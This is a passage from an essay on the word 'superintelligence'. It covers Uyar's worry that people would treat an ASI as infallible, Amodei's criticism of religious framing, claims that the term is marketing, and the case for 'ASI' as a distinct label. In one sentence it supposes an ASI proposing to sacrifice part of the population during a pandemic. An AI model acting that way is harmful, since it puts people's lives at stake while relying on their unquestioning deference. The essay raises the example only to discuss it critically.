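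Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, writes more about the machine than the word, and argues that people may come to treat an ASI as infallible. People don't check the answer when a cheap pocket calculator multiplies two five-digit numbers, and Uyar argues that they might trust an ASI in the same way over a far wider range of tasks. Uyar also compares an ASI's computing power, access to information and presence on every connected device with the omnipotence, omniscience and omnipresence of a god.

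Uyar worries that people would stop questioning an ASI's decisions. He imagines an ASI that has eradicated several diseases and then, in a pandemic, proposes to sacrifice a small part of the population to save millions. He calls government by such a machine a "technocratic theocracy". But people in this story trust the ASI because of its record, and they would presumably trust it just as much under a duller name. Although the argument gives a reason to worry about deference to capable machines, it gives little reason to avoid the word "superintelligence".

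Uyar's definition shows how scholarly terms get mixed up as they spread. He gives a version of Bostrom's 1997 definition, then writes "in other words" and gives a version of the 2014 one, as if the two set the same standard.

Amodei made a similar criticism from inside the industry in his October 2024 essay. He objected to company leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and thought it dangerous to describe practical goals in religious terms. His criticism carries some weight because he had no commercial reason to play down AI, although a sober tone can also help a company's reputation.

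The charge that the term is marketing applies most strongly to the official American usage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump was "ushering in Super Intelligence", although only the name had changed. The headline of TechRadar's *Trump wants to rename Artificial Intelligence ‘Super Intelligence’* argues that his real message was that he did not want to regulate the technology. Trump had given some support to this view at the United Nations, where he said of super intelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

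The evidence about companies is more mixed. "Personal superintelligence" is an attractive name for an assistant, and Altman's forecasts may have helped OpenAI raise money. But OpenAI's leaders first used the word prominently in a post calling for international inspections. People who want to prohibit the technology also use the word, which suggests that it does not serve only to sell AI.

The best argument for a separate name is that some problems arise only above the human level. OpenAI's Superalignment team needed a word for systems whose work people could no longer check, because methods that work for a chatbot might fail on those systems. Legislators need one if they want to restrict such systems without restricting ordinary software. "AI" is too broad for either purpose, and "AGI" usually refers to a lower level of capability.

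Trump's order has made "superintelligence" less reliable for this purpose in the United States, especially in speech, where the one-word and two-word forms sound the same. Spelling is also an unreliable guide in older texts, since Goldman Sachs printed Brockman's phrase as two words in 2023. "Artificial superintelligence" and "ASI" still refer only to machines beyond the human level, so American officials who want to be understood now have a better reason to use them than Barrat had in 2013.
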